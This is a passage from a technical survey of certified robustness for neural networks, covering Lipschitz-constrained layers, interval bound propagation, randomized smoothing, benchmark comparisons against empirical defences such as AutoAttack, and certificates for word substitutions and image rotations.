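V is an unrestricted matrix with fewer columns than rows. W reverses every direction in the span of V's columns and leaves perpendicular directions unchanged. For example, if V is the single column (1, 1), W turns the input (3, 4) into (−4, −3), and both have length 5. Because V has fewer columns than rows, the matrix to invert is small. A single such layer can't represent every orthogonal matrix, but deep networks of these layers performed as well as those with more general layers.

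Lai and colleagues also changed the loss. They argue that a network with L = 1 has too little capacity to give every image a large margin. Their loss therefore reduces the reward for increasing margins that are already large, which leaves more capacity for the other images.

Hu and colleagues built the largest networks of this type, using an architecture called LipNeXt. Each training update multiplies the weight matrix by a nearly orthogonal matrix, and a correction after each pass through the data removes the accumulated error. They replaced convolutions by shifting some channels one pixel to the side, after proving that a single-channel convolution preserves all lengths only if it just shifts the image and possibly reverses its sign.

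The table compares results on CIFAR-10. The last three columns give certified accuracy at three ℓ2 radii, and "generated" means that training also used images from a diffusion model.

| Network | Parameters | Standard | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet | 68 million | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt, small | 64 million | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt, large | 256 million | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
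| BRO layers, generated | 68 million | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt, generated | 512 million | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

Generated images made more difference than the type of layer. With them, seven earlier ways of controlling the Lipschitz constant, including BRO, all scored between 76.4% and 78.3% at 36/255. But the benefit has limits. Brau and colleagues cite a measurement that each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set added about 5% to certified accuracy.

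On full-size ImageNet photographs, a LipNeXt network with two billion parameters certified 41.2% of the images at a radius of 36/255. BRONet, with 86 million parameters, certified 37.6%, or 40.7% with generated images. At a radius of 1.0, LipNeXt certified 22.4%, compared with 14.2% for an earlier network. Diffusion denoising, a smoothing method, had certified 54.3% at that radius in 2022, so smoothing is still far ahead there. However, it needs thousands of passes through two large networks, while LipNeXt needs one pass and gives a certificate without a statistical risk.

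### ℓ∞-distance networks and SortNet

Orthogonal layers are a poor choice for ℓ∞ robustness because they can enlarge ℓ∞ perturbations. For example, the matrix with rows (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6) is orthogonal, but raising both inputs by 0.1 raises the first output by 0.14. With d inputs, each layer can enlarge the perturbation by a factor of up to √d.

ℓ∞-distance networks use a different kind of unit. Instead of a weighted sum, each unit computes its input's ℓ∞ distance from a stored point w, plus a constant:

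output = max over i of |z_i − w_i| + b

If each input to a unit changes by at most ε, each difference |z_i − w_i| changes by at most ε, and so does the unit's output, which is the largest of these differences. A network made of these units therefore has a Lipschitz constant of 1 in the ℓ∞ norm at any depth. Changing the network's input by at most ε moves each logit by at most ε, so the certified ℓ∞ radius is half the margin between the two largest logits.

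If z = (0.6, 0.2), w = (0.1, 0.5) and b = 0, the absolute differences are 0.5 and 0.3, so the output is 0.5, the larger of the two. A small change to the second input has no effect on the output. This makes training harder, since each unit passes a gradient back to just one of its inputs.

SortNet, from *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022), generalises this unit. It sorts the differences from largest to smallest and takes their weighted sum. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the output in the example is 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.44, which depends on both inputs. Sorting can't enlarge an ℓ∞ change, so the Lipschitz constant is still at most 1 if the absolute values of the weights sum to at most 1. An ℓ∞-distance network is the special case where the largest difference has weight 1 and the others have weight 0.

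### Converting between ℓ2 and ℓ∞

A certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius and one at an ℓ∞ radius answer different questions, because neither ball usually contains the other. For an image with d values,

‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ √d · ‖δ‖∞

A CIFAR-10 image has d = 3,072 values, so √d is about 55.4. An ℓ2 certificate of radius 0.5 therefore guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only 0.5/55.4 = 0.009, or 2.3/255. The corners of an ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255 lie at an ℓ2 distance of 55.4 × 8/255 = 1.74 from its center. However, the ℓ2 ball of radius 0.5 also includes changing a single value by 127 levels, while the ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255 includes changes of at most 8 levels per value.

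Radii in ℓ2 and ℓ∞ are both written as fractions of 255, but they aren't directly comparable. An ℓ2 radius of 36/255 guarantees robustness only to ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 0.65/255, which is less than one brightness level and far below an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. LipNeXt's 73.2% certified accuracy at ℓ2 radius 36/255 therefore can't be ranked against the roughly 35% that interval-based methods reach at ℓ∞ radius 8/255.

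Converting an ℓ2 certificate to ℓ∞ gives a valid lower bound on certified accuracy. The corners of the ℓ∞ ball of radius 2/255 are at an ℓ2 distance of 0.43, so the 65.5% that Carlini and colleagues certified at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 also holds for 2/255 in ℓ∞. This is about the same as AD-CERT's 65.2%, although the smoothed classifier used more training data and its certificates carry the usual statistical risk. At 8/255, the required ℓ2 radius is 1.74, which is too large for the conversion to be useful. In Dhar and colleagues' comparison, the strongest existing smoothing method certified 19.7% of CIFAR-10 images at the smaller radius of 1.5.

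### Why smoothing struggles with ℓ∞

Two papers from 2020 cast doubt, for ℓ∞, on Cohen and colleagues' hope that other kinds of noise would suit other norms. In *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, Blum, Dick and colleagues proved that if noise guarantees an ℓ∞ radius for every possible base classifier, its variance in at least 99% of pixel values must grow in proportion to the number of pixel values. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* shows that if the noise is independent and identically distributed across pixels, no distribution scales substantially better with dimension than Gaussian noise.

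On full-size ImageNet photographs, where d is 150,528, smoothing must certify an ℓ2 radius of about 12.2 to guarantee an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. Even if all 100,000 noisy copies received the same label, σ would have to be at least 3.2, more than three times the range from black to white.

Higher resolution does not by itself weaken the ℓ∞ guarantee. Cohen and colleagues point out that larger versions of the same picture tolerate more noise. If each pixel of a 56×56 image becomes a 4×4 block, averaging the 16 noisy values in each block reduces the noise's standard deviation by a factor of 4. A network could then tolerate a σ four times as large, which exactly offsets the fourfold increase in √d.

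Blum and colleagues' theorem covers only guarantees that hold for every base classifier. A certificate that also used knowledge of the particular network could avoid the limit, but smoothing would then no longer treat the network as a black box.

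## Certified accuracy compared with empirical defences

In 2018, Gowal and colleagues proved that their best CIFAR-10 network was robust at a radius of 8/255 on 32.04% of the test images (all radii in this section are ℓ∞). By 2026, the best ReLU network in a comparison by Melis and colleagues had reached a certified accuracy of 35.84%. Empirical defences, which come without proofs, have improved much faster, from about 46% accuracy under PGD in 2017 to more than 70% under stronger attacks. These figures can't be compared directly, because the networks differ in size, training data and tuning. Certified accuracy is also a lower bound on true robust accuracy, while accuracy under attack is an upper bound.

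### Progress since 2018

Each cell of the table gives standard accuracy, then certified accuracy. The first row comes from Gowal and colleagues, and Melis and colleagues collected the others.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP, 2018 | 70.16% / 50.02% | 49.49% / 32.04% | – |
| IBP, retuned | 67.49% / 55.99% | 48.51% / 35.28% | 26.77% / 19.82% |
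| SABR | 77.86% / 63.61% | 52.71% / 35.34% | 30.58% / 20.96% |
| TAPS or STAPS | 77.05% / 64.21% | 49.96% / 35.25% | 30.63% / 22.31% |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82% / 64.41% | 54.28% / 35.41% | 35.97% / 27.73% |
| CC-Dist | 81.55% / 64.60% | 55.13% / 35.52% | 43.78% / 27.88% |
| AD-CERT | 79.21% / 65.08% | 53.69% / 35.84% | 40.06% / 28.19% |
| SortNet | 67.72% / 56.94% | 54.84% / 40.39% | 25.69% / 18.18% |

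The progress did not come from larger networks. The newer ReLU networks all use CNN7, a standard seven-layer architecture that has about 230,000 hidden units on CIFAR-10, about the same number as Gowal and colleagues' large network.

Better verifiers don't fully explain the improvement either. The 2018 networks classified 54.91% of the images correctly under PGD at 2/255 and 34.77% at 8/255, so no sound verifier could have certified more. Every later method in the table exceeds both figures.

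Certified accuracy at radius 2/255 rose by 15 percentage points from IBP in 2018 to AD-CERT. At 8/255 it rose by only 3.8 points, 3.2 of which came from training plain IBP with newer techniques. Combined losses and distillation have added about half a point of certified accuracy at this radius, along with 5 points of standard accuracy.

SortNet, a 2022 network whose units cannot enlarge an ℓ∞ perturbation, still has the highest certified accuracy at radius 8/255, but it does much worse than the best ReLU networks at smaller radii. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks are fundamentally limited at 8/255.

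### CTBench: the same methods, tuned again

Published results from different groups are hard to compare because each group used its own software, training schedule and tuning. In 2025, Yuhao Mao, Stefan Balauca and Martin Vechev released CTBench, a library that implements the main methods consistently. They also retuned each method by grid search, which tries combinations of settings from a fixed list. The retuned IBP, SABR, TAPS and MTL-IBP figures in the table come from this work.

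At 2/255, retuning raised IBP's certified accuracy from 52.85% to 55.99%, SABR's from 62.84% to 63.61%, and MTL-IBP's from 63.24% to 64.41%. At 8/255, the four retuned methods were within 0.16 points of each other, or 16 images out of 10,000.

CTBench's search optimised only certified accuracy, which often lowered standard accuracy. For MTL-IBP at 2/255, standard accuracy fell by 1.3 points while certified accuracy rose by 1.2. Whether this is an improvement depends on which accuracy matters more to the user.

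Melis and colleagues built AD-CERT on the same library. Their evaluation first removes misclassified images and then runs AutoAttack. The remaining images go through increasingly strong verifiers, starting with IBP, then CROWN, α-CROWN and finally α,β-CROWN with branch and bound, for up to 1,000 seconds per image. The CC-Dist figures come from De Palma's evaluation, which used different verification software and a 600-second limit. They also come from single training runs and are slightly higher than the six-run averages given earlier.

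### Whole trade-off curves

In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Konstantin Kaulen, Hadar Shavit and Holger Hoos objected to comparing methods at a single setting. Every method can gain certified accuracy by giving up some standard accuracy, so the result depends on how much each group chose to give up.

They compared the methods' Pareto fronts instead. A setting is on a method's Pareto front if no other setting is better on one kind of accuracy and at least as good on the other. Suppose three settings give standard and certified accuracies of 82% and 63%, 80% and 64%, and 79% and 63%. The first two are on the front, but the third is not, because the second has higher accuracy on both measures.

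For each method, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos searched over more than ten settings at once, including the optimiser, the length of each training phase, the training radius and the loss weights. A statistical model predicted both accuracies from the results so far, and the search then tried the combination that seemed likely to extend the front most. They trained 300 networks per method and benchmark. Branch and bound would have taken too long on all of them, so they used fast bounds such as CROWN during the search and then evaluated a selection of the best networks with α,β-CROWN.

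The fast bounds predicted the final certified accuracy very well at 8/255 but sometimes poorly at 2/255, where the rank correlation between the fast and final certified accuracy was only 0.33 among the ten MTL-IBP networks on the front. The search may therefore have missed some good settings.

Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos tabulated two points from each front. The table shows whichever has the higher certified accuracy, again after the standard accuracy.

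| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 69.18% / 55.99% | 50.98% / 35.35% | 32.12% / 21.60% |
| CROWN-IBP | 76.33% / 60.94% | 52.47% / 34.41% | 30.82% / 22.20% |
| SABR | 80.15% / 64.44% | 54.93% / 34.96% | 40.61% / 28.86% |
| MTL-IBP | 79.87% / 64.54% | 54.18% / 35.27% | 39.75% / 30.67% |

Earlier researchers had evidently undertuned the older methods. At 2/255, CROWN-IBP, from 2019, gained 8.7 points of standard accuracy and 3.8 points of certified accuracy over its CTBench result. SABR gained even more on TinyImageNet, 10.0 and 7.9 points, but its CTBench result on that dataset was unusually weak. De Palma's SABR networks had already averaged 41.1% standard and 26.5% certified accuracy.

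One cause of the undertuning was that later researchers had stopped gradually shifting weight from the loss on unperturbed images to the worst-case loss, as Gowal and colleagues had done. CTBench trained IBP and CROWN-IBP on the worst-case loss alone after a short warm-up. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos found the gradual shift important for both methods. For MTL-IBP on TinyImageNet, reducing the weight on the interval bounds and training with larger radii mattered most.

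At 8/255, even 300 attempts per method often failed to improve on the certified accuracies already known. The four methods in the table are within a point of each other, and all of them contribute to the combined front. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos conclude that progress at large radii has stalled. They see a similar barrier on MNIST at ε = 0.3, where retuned IBP certified 94.00% of the images and AD-CERT 93.98%.

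### AD-CERT against the retuned methods

Melis and colleagues describe AD-CERT as the best method for ReLU networks on all five of their benchmarks, but they took most of their comparison figures from CTBench. Its lead is much smaller against the newer figures, and on TinyImageNet it disappears:

- On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, AD-CERT certifies 0.5 points more than MTL-IBP, with 0.7 points less standard accuracy.
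- On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, it certifies 0.5 points more than IBP and has 2.7 points more standard accuracy.
- On TinyImageNet, MTL-IBP certifies 2.5 points more than AD-CERT, with 0.3 points less standard accuracy.

Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos ignore differences of up to 0.5 points, because repeated training runs of the same method varied by about that much. By this standard, AD-CERT's lead on CIFAR-10 is marginal. But Melis and colleagues tuned AD-CERT only lightly and by hand, so a search of 300 networks might well improve its results.

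None of the ReLU methods is best overall. AD-CERT has the highest certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by a small margin, and MTL-IBP has the highest on TinyImageNet. CC-Dist and SABR are better choices for users who want more standard accuracy. SABR's other tabulated result at 2/255 is 81.96% standard and 64.11% certified accuracy, close to CC-Dist's 81.55% and 64.60%, and SABR does not require a teacher network. At this radius, tuning therefore seems to have achieved about as much as distillation.

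### Tuning on the test set, and verification time

Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos call the usual practice of choosing settings by test-set results clearly problematic, but they followed it to keep their results comparable. To measure its effect on CIFAR-10, they repeated the search with 20% of the training images set aside for choosing settings and used the test images only at the end.

At 2/255, every method's front was worse than the one tuned on the test set, and at 8/255 almost every point was worse. The published accuracies in both tables are therefore probably somewhat higher than they would be on new images. The experiment may exaggerate the effect, because setting images aside also leaves fewer for training.

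Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos also examined how long a verifier needs to run. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, verifying the selected MTL-IBP networks at 2/255 took 1,311 hours in total. A limit of 100 seconds reduced this to 208 hours and left the front nearly unchanged. (The paper describes the saving as more than tenfold, but these totals give a factor of about six.) On TinyImageNet, the limit had to be about 250 seconds. Longer limits allow the verifier to certify a few more images for every method but rarely change which settings are best. They argue that researchers should aim for networks that can be verified quickly, instead of using ever longer limits to certify a few more images.

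### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Empirical defences need a common standard of comparison too. Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein provided one in 2020 with AutoAttack, which combines four attacks. An image counts as robust only if all four fail.

Two of the attacks are versions of PGD that adjust their step size automatically. One maximises the usual cross-entropy loss, which a simple change to the network can make useless. Suppose the three highest logits are 4.1, 2.6 and −0.3, and the designer multiplies all logits by 100. The predictions stay the same, but the margin between the two highest logits grows from 1.5 to 150. The gradient is then proportional to about e^(−150), which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The other attack uses a loss that divides the margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits. This ratio is 1.5/4.4 before the change and 150/440 after it, so the factor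 of 100 cancels.

The third attack searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random changes and uses only the network's outputs, so it still works when gradients are useless.

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks defences by their robustness to these attacks. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, counted 98 adversarially trained networks on the leaderboard for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. On average, they had 87.5% standard accuracy and 53.4% accuracy under AutoAttack. The latter figure is far higher than the certified accuracy of any network in the first table.

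### The strongest networks on CIFAR-10

In June 2026, Wang's *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* listed a 2024 network by Brian Bartoldson and colleagues as first on RobustBench for CIFAR-10. Wang measured its standard accuracy at 93.7% and its accuracy under attack at 74.1%. This test was lighter than the official one, using a quarter of the test images, 40 attack steps instead of 100, and three of AutoAttack's four attacks. Wang estimates that the lighter test raises accuracy under attack by about 0.5 points, which puts the official score at about 73.6%.

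A month later, Bunzel named a different network as the most robust, with 93.6% standard accuracy and 75.28% under AutoAttack. Sajjad Amini and colleagues built it by adding a step called MeanSparse to a trained network, which removes small variations in the network's internal values. The two rankings conflict, possibly because RobustBench also records successful attacks from outside AutoAttack, so a network with a higher AutoAttack score can still rank lower. Either way, the best accuracy under attack is roughly 74%, about twice AD-CERT's certified accuracy.

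Wang's own work shows how uncertain such scores can be. Wang replaced the last layer of Bartoldson and colleagues' network with one that compares each image with typical examples of every class. This raised measured accuracy under attack from 74.1% to 76.4%. But the new layer depends on provisional predictions that can change abruptly, so its gradients are a poor guide for ordinary attacks. Wang therefore created attack images using two substitute networks with more useful gradients, tested those images on the real network, and also ran Square Attack. This is a serious attempt to avoid the mistakes that Athalye and colleagues exposed in 2018, but a better attack could still remove the gain.

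### Teachers and students with the same architecture

The teachers used for distillation allow a more controlled comparison because they have the same architecture and training images as their students. The table uses figures from Melis and colleagues, and "AA" means accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Dataset and ε | Teacher, standard | Teacher, AA | Student, standard | Student, AA | Student, certified |
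|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.43% | 93.83% | 98.85% | 94.64% | 93.98% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 88.67% | 72.41% | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 73.55% | 41.99% | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 46.78% | 33.16% | 40.06% | 31.14% | 28.19% |

Melis and colleagues put the teachers' certified accuracy at about zero because α,β-CROWN could not verify any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. De Palma tested similar teachers on 500 images per dataset, and the verifier certified none at 8/255 and 1.2% at 2/255, but 17.4% on TinyImageNet. At 17.4%, a sample of ten images would contain no certifiable ones about 15% of the time, so ten images are too few to show that the TinyImageNet teacher is impossible to certify.

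On MNIST at ε = 0.3, the student is provably robust on more images than the teacher classifies correctly under attack, and its standard accuracy is only 0.6 points lower than the teacher's.

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the gap between AD-CERT's 35.8% and Bartoldson and colleagues' 73.6% is about 38 points. The teacher's results divide it into three parts:

- On 0.9% of the images, the student withstood AutoAttack but the verifier found no proof.
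- The student's accuracy under attack is 5.3 points lower than the teacher's, which is the price of making this architecture verifiable.
- The remaining 31.6 points separate the teacher from Bartoldson and colleagues' network, although neither is certified.

Most of the gap therefore comes from advantages that the strongest empirical defences have over a small network trained only on CIFAR-10. The verifier and the direct effects of certified training account for less of it.

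The student's robust accuracy is 5.3 points below the teacher's, but its standard accuracy is almost 20 points below. With a different teacher, whose standard accuracy was 78.95%, the gap in standard accuracy was 25 points. The student's correct predictions are more stable, though, withstanding AutoAttack on 68% of the images it classifies correctly, compared with 57% for the teacher. Its robust accuracy is therefore lower because it misclassifies many images even without any perturbation.

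### Network size, data and computation

Bartoldson and colleagues used a WideResNet-94-16, a residual network with 94 layers and 16 times the basic width. It has about 366 million parameters, more than 20 times CNN7's 17 million. They trained it on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images and many artificial images from a generative model.

Wang puts its training computation at over 10^21 arithmetic operations. Melis and colleagues trained the 8/255 student in 4.4 hours on part of one A100 graphics processor. At the processor's top speed, that is at most about 2 × 10^18 operations, several hundred times fewer than Wang's figure.

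There is little evidence so far that certified training could close the gap with the same resources. In the experiments on width described earlier, doubling the width of CNN7 slightly lowered IBP's certified accuracy at 8/255. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos also tried five architectures at 2/255. The wide version of CNN7 gave very good results, but the standard version supplied more than half of SABR's combined front. Their 300-second time limit may have favoured smaller networks. De Palma notes that generated images help networks such as SortNet, but nobody has shown a gain from size and data close to 30 points at this radius.

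Verification also limits how large a network can be. Certifying the CIFAR-10 test set took Melis and colleagues about 10 hours at 8/255, more than twice as long as training the student, and about three days at 2/255, even though these networks were trained to be easy to verify. The 8/255 teacher is no larger than its student, yet De Palma's verifier could not certify any of 500 images for a teacher of that kind. Present methods presumably cannot produce useful certificates at 8/255 for an adversarially trained network 20 times as large.

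### The cost in standard accuracy

Empirical defences also lower standard accuracy, but by much less. Bunzel compared RobustBench's networks with ordinarily trained networks of the same or a similar architecture. On unperturbed images, the robust networks were less accurate by an average of 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, 8.5 points on ImageNet at 4/255 and 17.5 points on CIFAR-100 at 8/255.

About half of these comparisons use a related architecture because no figure existed for the exact one. With exact matches only, the loss is 7.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 14.0 on CIFAR-100, so using related architectures mainly affects the CIFAR-100 result.

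The ten most robust CIFAR-10 networks average 93.7% standard accuracy, less than 6 points below the best ordinary classifier. AD-CERT's network for 8/255 perturbations misclassifies 46% of unperturbed images, compared with 6% for Bartoldson and colleagues' network. For a user who rarely faces an attacker, this difference in accuracy will usually matter more than the certificate.

### Certified training against attacks

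Interval bounds might still be useful to someone who wants only empirical robustness. *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (De Palma, Durand and colleagues, 2024) tested this on the kind of adversarial training that needs the least compute, in which the attack takes a single gradient step.

Single-step adversarial training can suddenly fail, which is called catastrophic overfitting. The network stays robust to single-step attacks, but its accuracy under PGD falls to about zero. One step finds a strong perturbation only if the loss is nearly linear within the ball, and the failure occurs when the network becomes strongly curved there. Networks trained with multi-step PGD tend to be more linear, and De Palma and colleagues found that these networks also have lower IBP losses. They therefore asked whether lowering the IBP loss directly would prevent the failure.

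Exp-IBP is a training loss that multiplies powers of the attack loss and the IBP loss. In some settings, single-step training with Exp-IBP matched or beat 5-step PGD training. With shallower networks, longer training and large perturbation radii on CIFAR-10, even a network trained with plain IBP was more robust to attacks than one trained with 10-step PGD.

MTL-IBP, which adds the two losses, was harder to use than Exp-IBP in deep networks, where the IBP loss can be enormous. Suppose the attack loss is 1.5 and the IBP loss is 10^10. With a weight of 10^(−5) on the IBP loss, the MTL-IBP total is about 100,000 and the attack loss hardly matters. If training reduces the IBP loss to 10, its contribution drops to 0.0001 and the total barely penalises wide intervals. With α = 0.01, the Exp-IBP total is about 1.9 in the first case and 1.5 in the second, and every tenfold reduction of the IBP loss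 lowers it by 2.3%. In an 18-layer network at 8/255, De Palma and colleagues could tune Exp-IBP to certify almost 20% of CIFAR-10 images with interval bounds alone, while MTL-IBP certified practically none.

They also proposed ForwAbs, which replaces the IBP loss and takes only one pass through the network. It prevented catastrophic overfitting too, with much less extra computation than Exp-IBP.

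Results from 2026 suggest that these benefits do not extend to stronger adversarial training. In the teacher–student comparisons by Melis and colleagues, the certified student was more robust to attack than its teacher only on MNIST at ε = 0.3. De Palma's CC-Dist students also scored below their teachers, for example 70.7% against 73.3% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255. Interval bounds can repair a weak form of adversarial training, but no result so far shows that they improve the strongest empirical defences.

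### What a user can conclude from each number

On 1,000 typical CIFAR-10 test images at 8/255, AD-CERT's network would classify about 537 correctly without perturbation. It would withstand AutoAttack on 367 of them, and the verifier would prove robustness for 358. Those 358 are safe from any attack within that radius, provided the verifier has no errors.

Bartoldson and colleagues' network would classify about 937 images correctly and withstand AutoAttack on about 736. A user can reasonably believe that known attacks fail on those images, but a new attack could lower the number, and no proof guarantees a minimum.

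The data do not prove that AD-CERT's teacher is more robust than the student. The teacher's true robust accuracy could be anywhere from near zero to 41.99%, while the student's lies between 35.84% and 36.69%, so AutoAttack overestimates the student's robustness by at most 0.85 points. This small gap is reassuring about AutoAttack, but a network trained for narrow intervals may also be easier to attack reliably than its teacher.

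The robust accuracy of Bartoldson and colleagues' network would be lower than AD-CERT's certified accuracy only if AutoAttack missed an adversarial example on more than half of the images that survive it. Errors that large did occur with defences that hid their gradients, such as thermometer encoding. But years of new attacks have not reduced the measured robustness of standard adversarial training by a comparable amount, so the network is very probably more robust on average.

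A user cannot tell from that average which predictions are safe. A verifier can check them one image at a time, and Melis and colleagues' complete evaluation at 8/255 took an average of 3.6 seconds per image.

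## 2019 to 2026: certificates beyond pixel changes, and their value for security

Most certificates described so far cover small changes to pixel values. Interval bound propagation (IBP) needs only a lower and an upper limit for each number that enters a network, so researchers could also apply it to text, rotated images and a network's weights. Researchers also debate how much security any of these certificates gives a deployed system.

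### Replacing words with synonyms

A text classifier represents each word by a list of numbers called a word vector. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) considers an attacker who can replace every word of a text with one of up to eight similar words, as long as the result is plausible according to a language model. The median film review in the paper's data had 10^31 possible versions.

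Jia and colleagues cover all the allowed substitutions by putting a box around the vectors of each word's substitutes. Suppose "best" has the vector (0.9, 0.4), "finest" (0.8, 0.1) and "better" (0.7, 0.5). The box runs from 0.7 to 0.9 in the first coordinate and from 0.1 to 0.5 in the second. If a unit adds the two coordinates, the sums for the three words are 1.3, 0.9 and 1.2, while the lowest sum in the box is 0.8, at a point that matches no word. The bound is slightly loose but valid, and IBP carries it through the rest of the network.

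The smallest box around a set of word vectors can contain a lot of empty space. For synonyms at (0, 0) and (1, 1), the box is a whole square, but after a 45° rotation both points lie along one axis and the box shrinks to a line. Jia and colleagues therefore trained an extra layer that transforms each word vector before they compute the box. Without this layer, they never certified more than 52.2% of the development examples for their convolutional network.

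Giving all synonyms the same vector would automatically make the network robust to synonym substitutions, but chains of similar words connect opposites. In a vocabulary of 50,000 words, 19,122 would share one vector, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

The table shows results for a convolutional network that classifies IMDB film reviews as positive or negative, and for a simpler network that judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither (SNLI). The attack is a genetic algorithm that combines and modifies promising substitutions.

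| Task | Training | Standard | Under attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | Ordinary | 89% | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| IMDB | Random substitutions added | – | 35.2% | 0.3% |
| IMDB | IBP | 81% | 75.0% | 74.2% |
| SNLI | Ordinary | 83% | 40.5% | 2.3% |
| SNLI | Random substitutions added | – | 68.5% | 7.7% |
| SNLI | IBP | 79% | 75.0% | 72.7% |

On IMDB, the attack and the certificates together narrowed the IBP network's true robust accuracy to a range of less than one percentage point. Certifying 1,000 reviews took 5 seconds, while attacking them took over 3 hours.

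### Limiting the number of changes

In *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019) studied an attacker who can change only a few words or characters. A box fits this limit poorly because it allows every word to change at once. Suppose a unit adds one number from each of 100 words, and each substitution can raise its word's number by 1. Three substitutions can raise the sum by at most 3, but the box allows it to rise by 100.

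Huang and colleagues replaced the box with a simplex that contains every sentence with up to three substitutions. Its corners are the original sentence and, for each possible single substitution, the original plus three times that change. Bounding the first layer requires only its values at the corners, which give the correct limit of 3 in the example. Later layers use ordinary interval bounds.

Their sets of changes were small enough to search completely, so they could measure true robust accuracy. These are the results for classifying sentences from film reviews, with up to three typing errors that each replace a letter with a neighbour on the keyboard:

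| Training | Standard | Under attack | Exhaustive search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.8% | 36.5% | 10.3% |
| Adversarial | 79.0% | 74.9% | 25.8% |
| IBP | 74.2% | 73.1% | 73.1% |

The adversarially trained network looked the most robust under attack, but the attack had missed a harmful set of typing errors on 49% of the sentences. With up to three synonym substitutions, the attack missed a harmful set on only 2.2% of the sentences. These substitutions gave at most 5,136 versions of a sentence, compared with 1.4 million for typing errors. The attack was a fast heuristic, so these results are weak evidence of how often stronger attacks on images miss harmful changes.

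Neither group certified large pretrained language models. *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) instead used randomized smoothing, taking a vote over the classifier's predictions on copies of a text with random synonym substitutions. The method also works with BERT, a large pretrained model. Ye, Gong and Liu report clearly better certified accuracy than earlier methods on film and product reviews.

### Interval bounds on long texts

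A recurrent model reads a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and updates a state of fixed size. IBP takes the same time for each token, but its errors can build up as the model reads. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, found that whether they build up depends on how the model updates its state.

In Mamba, a recurrent design that can read very long texts, each step replaces each number h in the state with a·h + u, where a is between 0 and 1. If a is 0.9 and u is uncertain by 0.01, the radius of the interval for h approaches 0.01/(1 − 0.9) = 0.1 and never exceeds it. Once IBP has intervals for a and u, the repeated updates add no further looseness.

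Some other models rotate their state. One of Xie and Alanwar's examples rotates a pair of state values by 45° at each step and shrinks its length by 15%, so the influence of early tokens fades. But interval bounds must enclose each rotated box in a larger upright box, so the interval radius grows by 20% per step. After 50 tokens, the box is thousands of times too wide. A disk keeps its shape when it rotates, and using disks instead of boxes gave useful bounds on two trained models of this kind for which boxes had given none.

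In older recurrent designs, LSTM and GRU, the state also controls its own update. When the single altered token was 16 places before the end of the text, the certified radius was at most 0.012% of the radius for the last token. When it was 128 places before the end, IBP certified nothing.

For Mamba and similar models, Xie and Alanwar divided the margin that IBP loses by the true effect of very small changes. This ratio hardly changed as they increased the text before a film review from 256 to 4,096 tokens. But in ordinarily trained models it was between about 500 and 178,000, and these models had no certificates against synonym substitution. Certified training reduced the ratio to about 2.

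Training on short texts can still miss a problem that appears in long ones. If a is 0.9999 and u is uncertain by 0.0001, the radius is 0.05 after 512 tokens but eventually approaches 1. Xie and Alanwar therefore derived and trained with a bound that covers any number of copies of an altered passage placed before the review. With minGRU, a simplified recurrent design, standard accuracy was 83.7%, and 72.2% of reviews were certified for any number of copies. Two of three Mamba models trained this way fell below 78% standard accuracy.

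These models had two layers and were tested on one task, and the certificates cover only a repeated passage. When Xie and Alanwar allowed any sequence made from a set of eight tokens, they could not certify any reviews.

### Rotation and scaling

Rotating an image by a few degrees can turn a black pixel white, so a small ℓ∞ ball does not contain the result. But the rotated images form a much smaller set than a ball, because a single angle determines every pixel. Each pixel's new value is a weighted average of the original pixels around the point that rotates into its position. Scaling works the same way, with a scale factor in place of the angle.

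An interval for each pixel discards this connection. Suppose that as the angle increases from 0° to 2°, one pixel rises from 0.2 to 0.8 while its neighbour falls from 0.8 to 0.2, so their sum is always 1. Separate intervals allow any sum from 0.4 to 1.6. If each pixel is instead bounded above and below by straight lines that vary with the angle and stay within 0.02 of its true value, the sum is bounded between 0.96 and 1.04. Intervals are the special case in which both lines are flat.

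DeepG, an earlier method, computes such lines by fitting them to sampled angles. It then moves them outwards to allow for the angles in between, using a limit on how fast each pixel can change. *Certified geometric robustness* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2026) replaced DeepG's slow solver and repeated searches with formulas that a graphics processor can evaluate for all pixels at once. The new version, Super-DeepG, divides the range of angles into short pieces and verifies each one with CROWN-style bounds.

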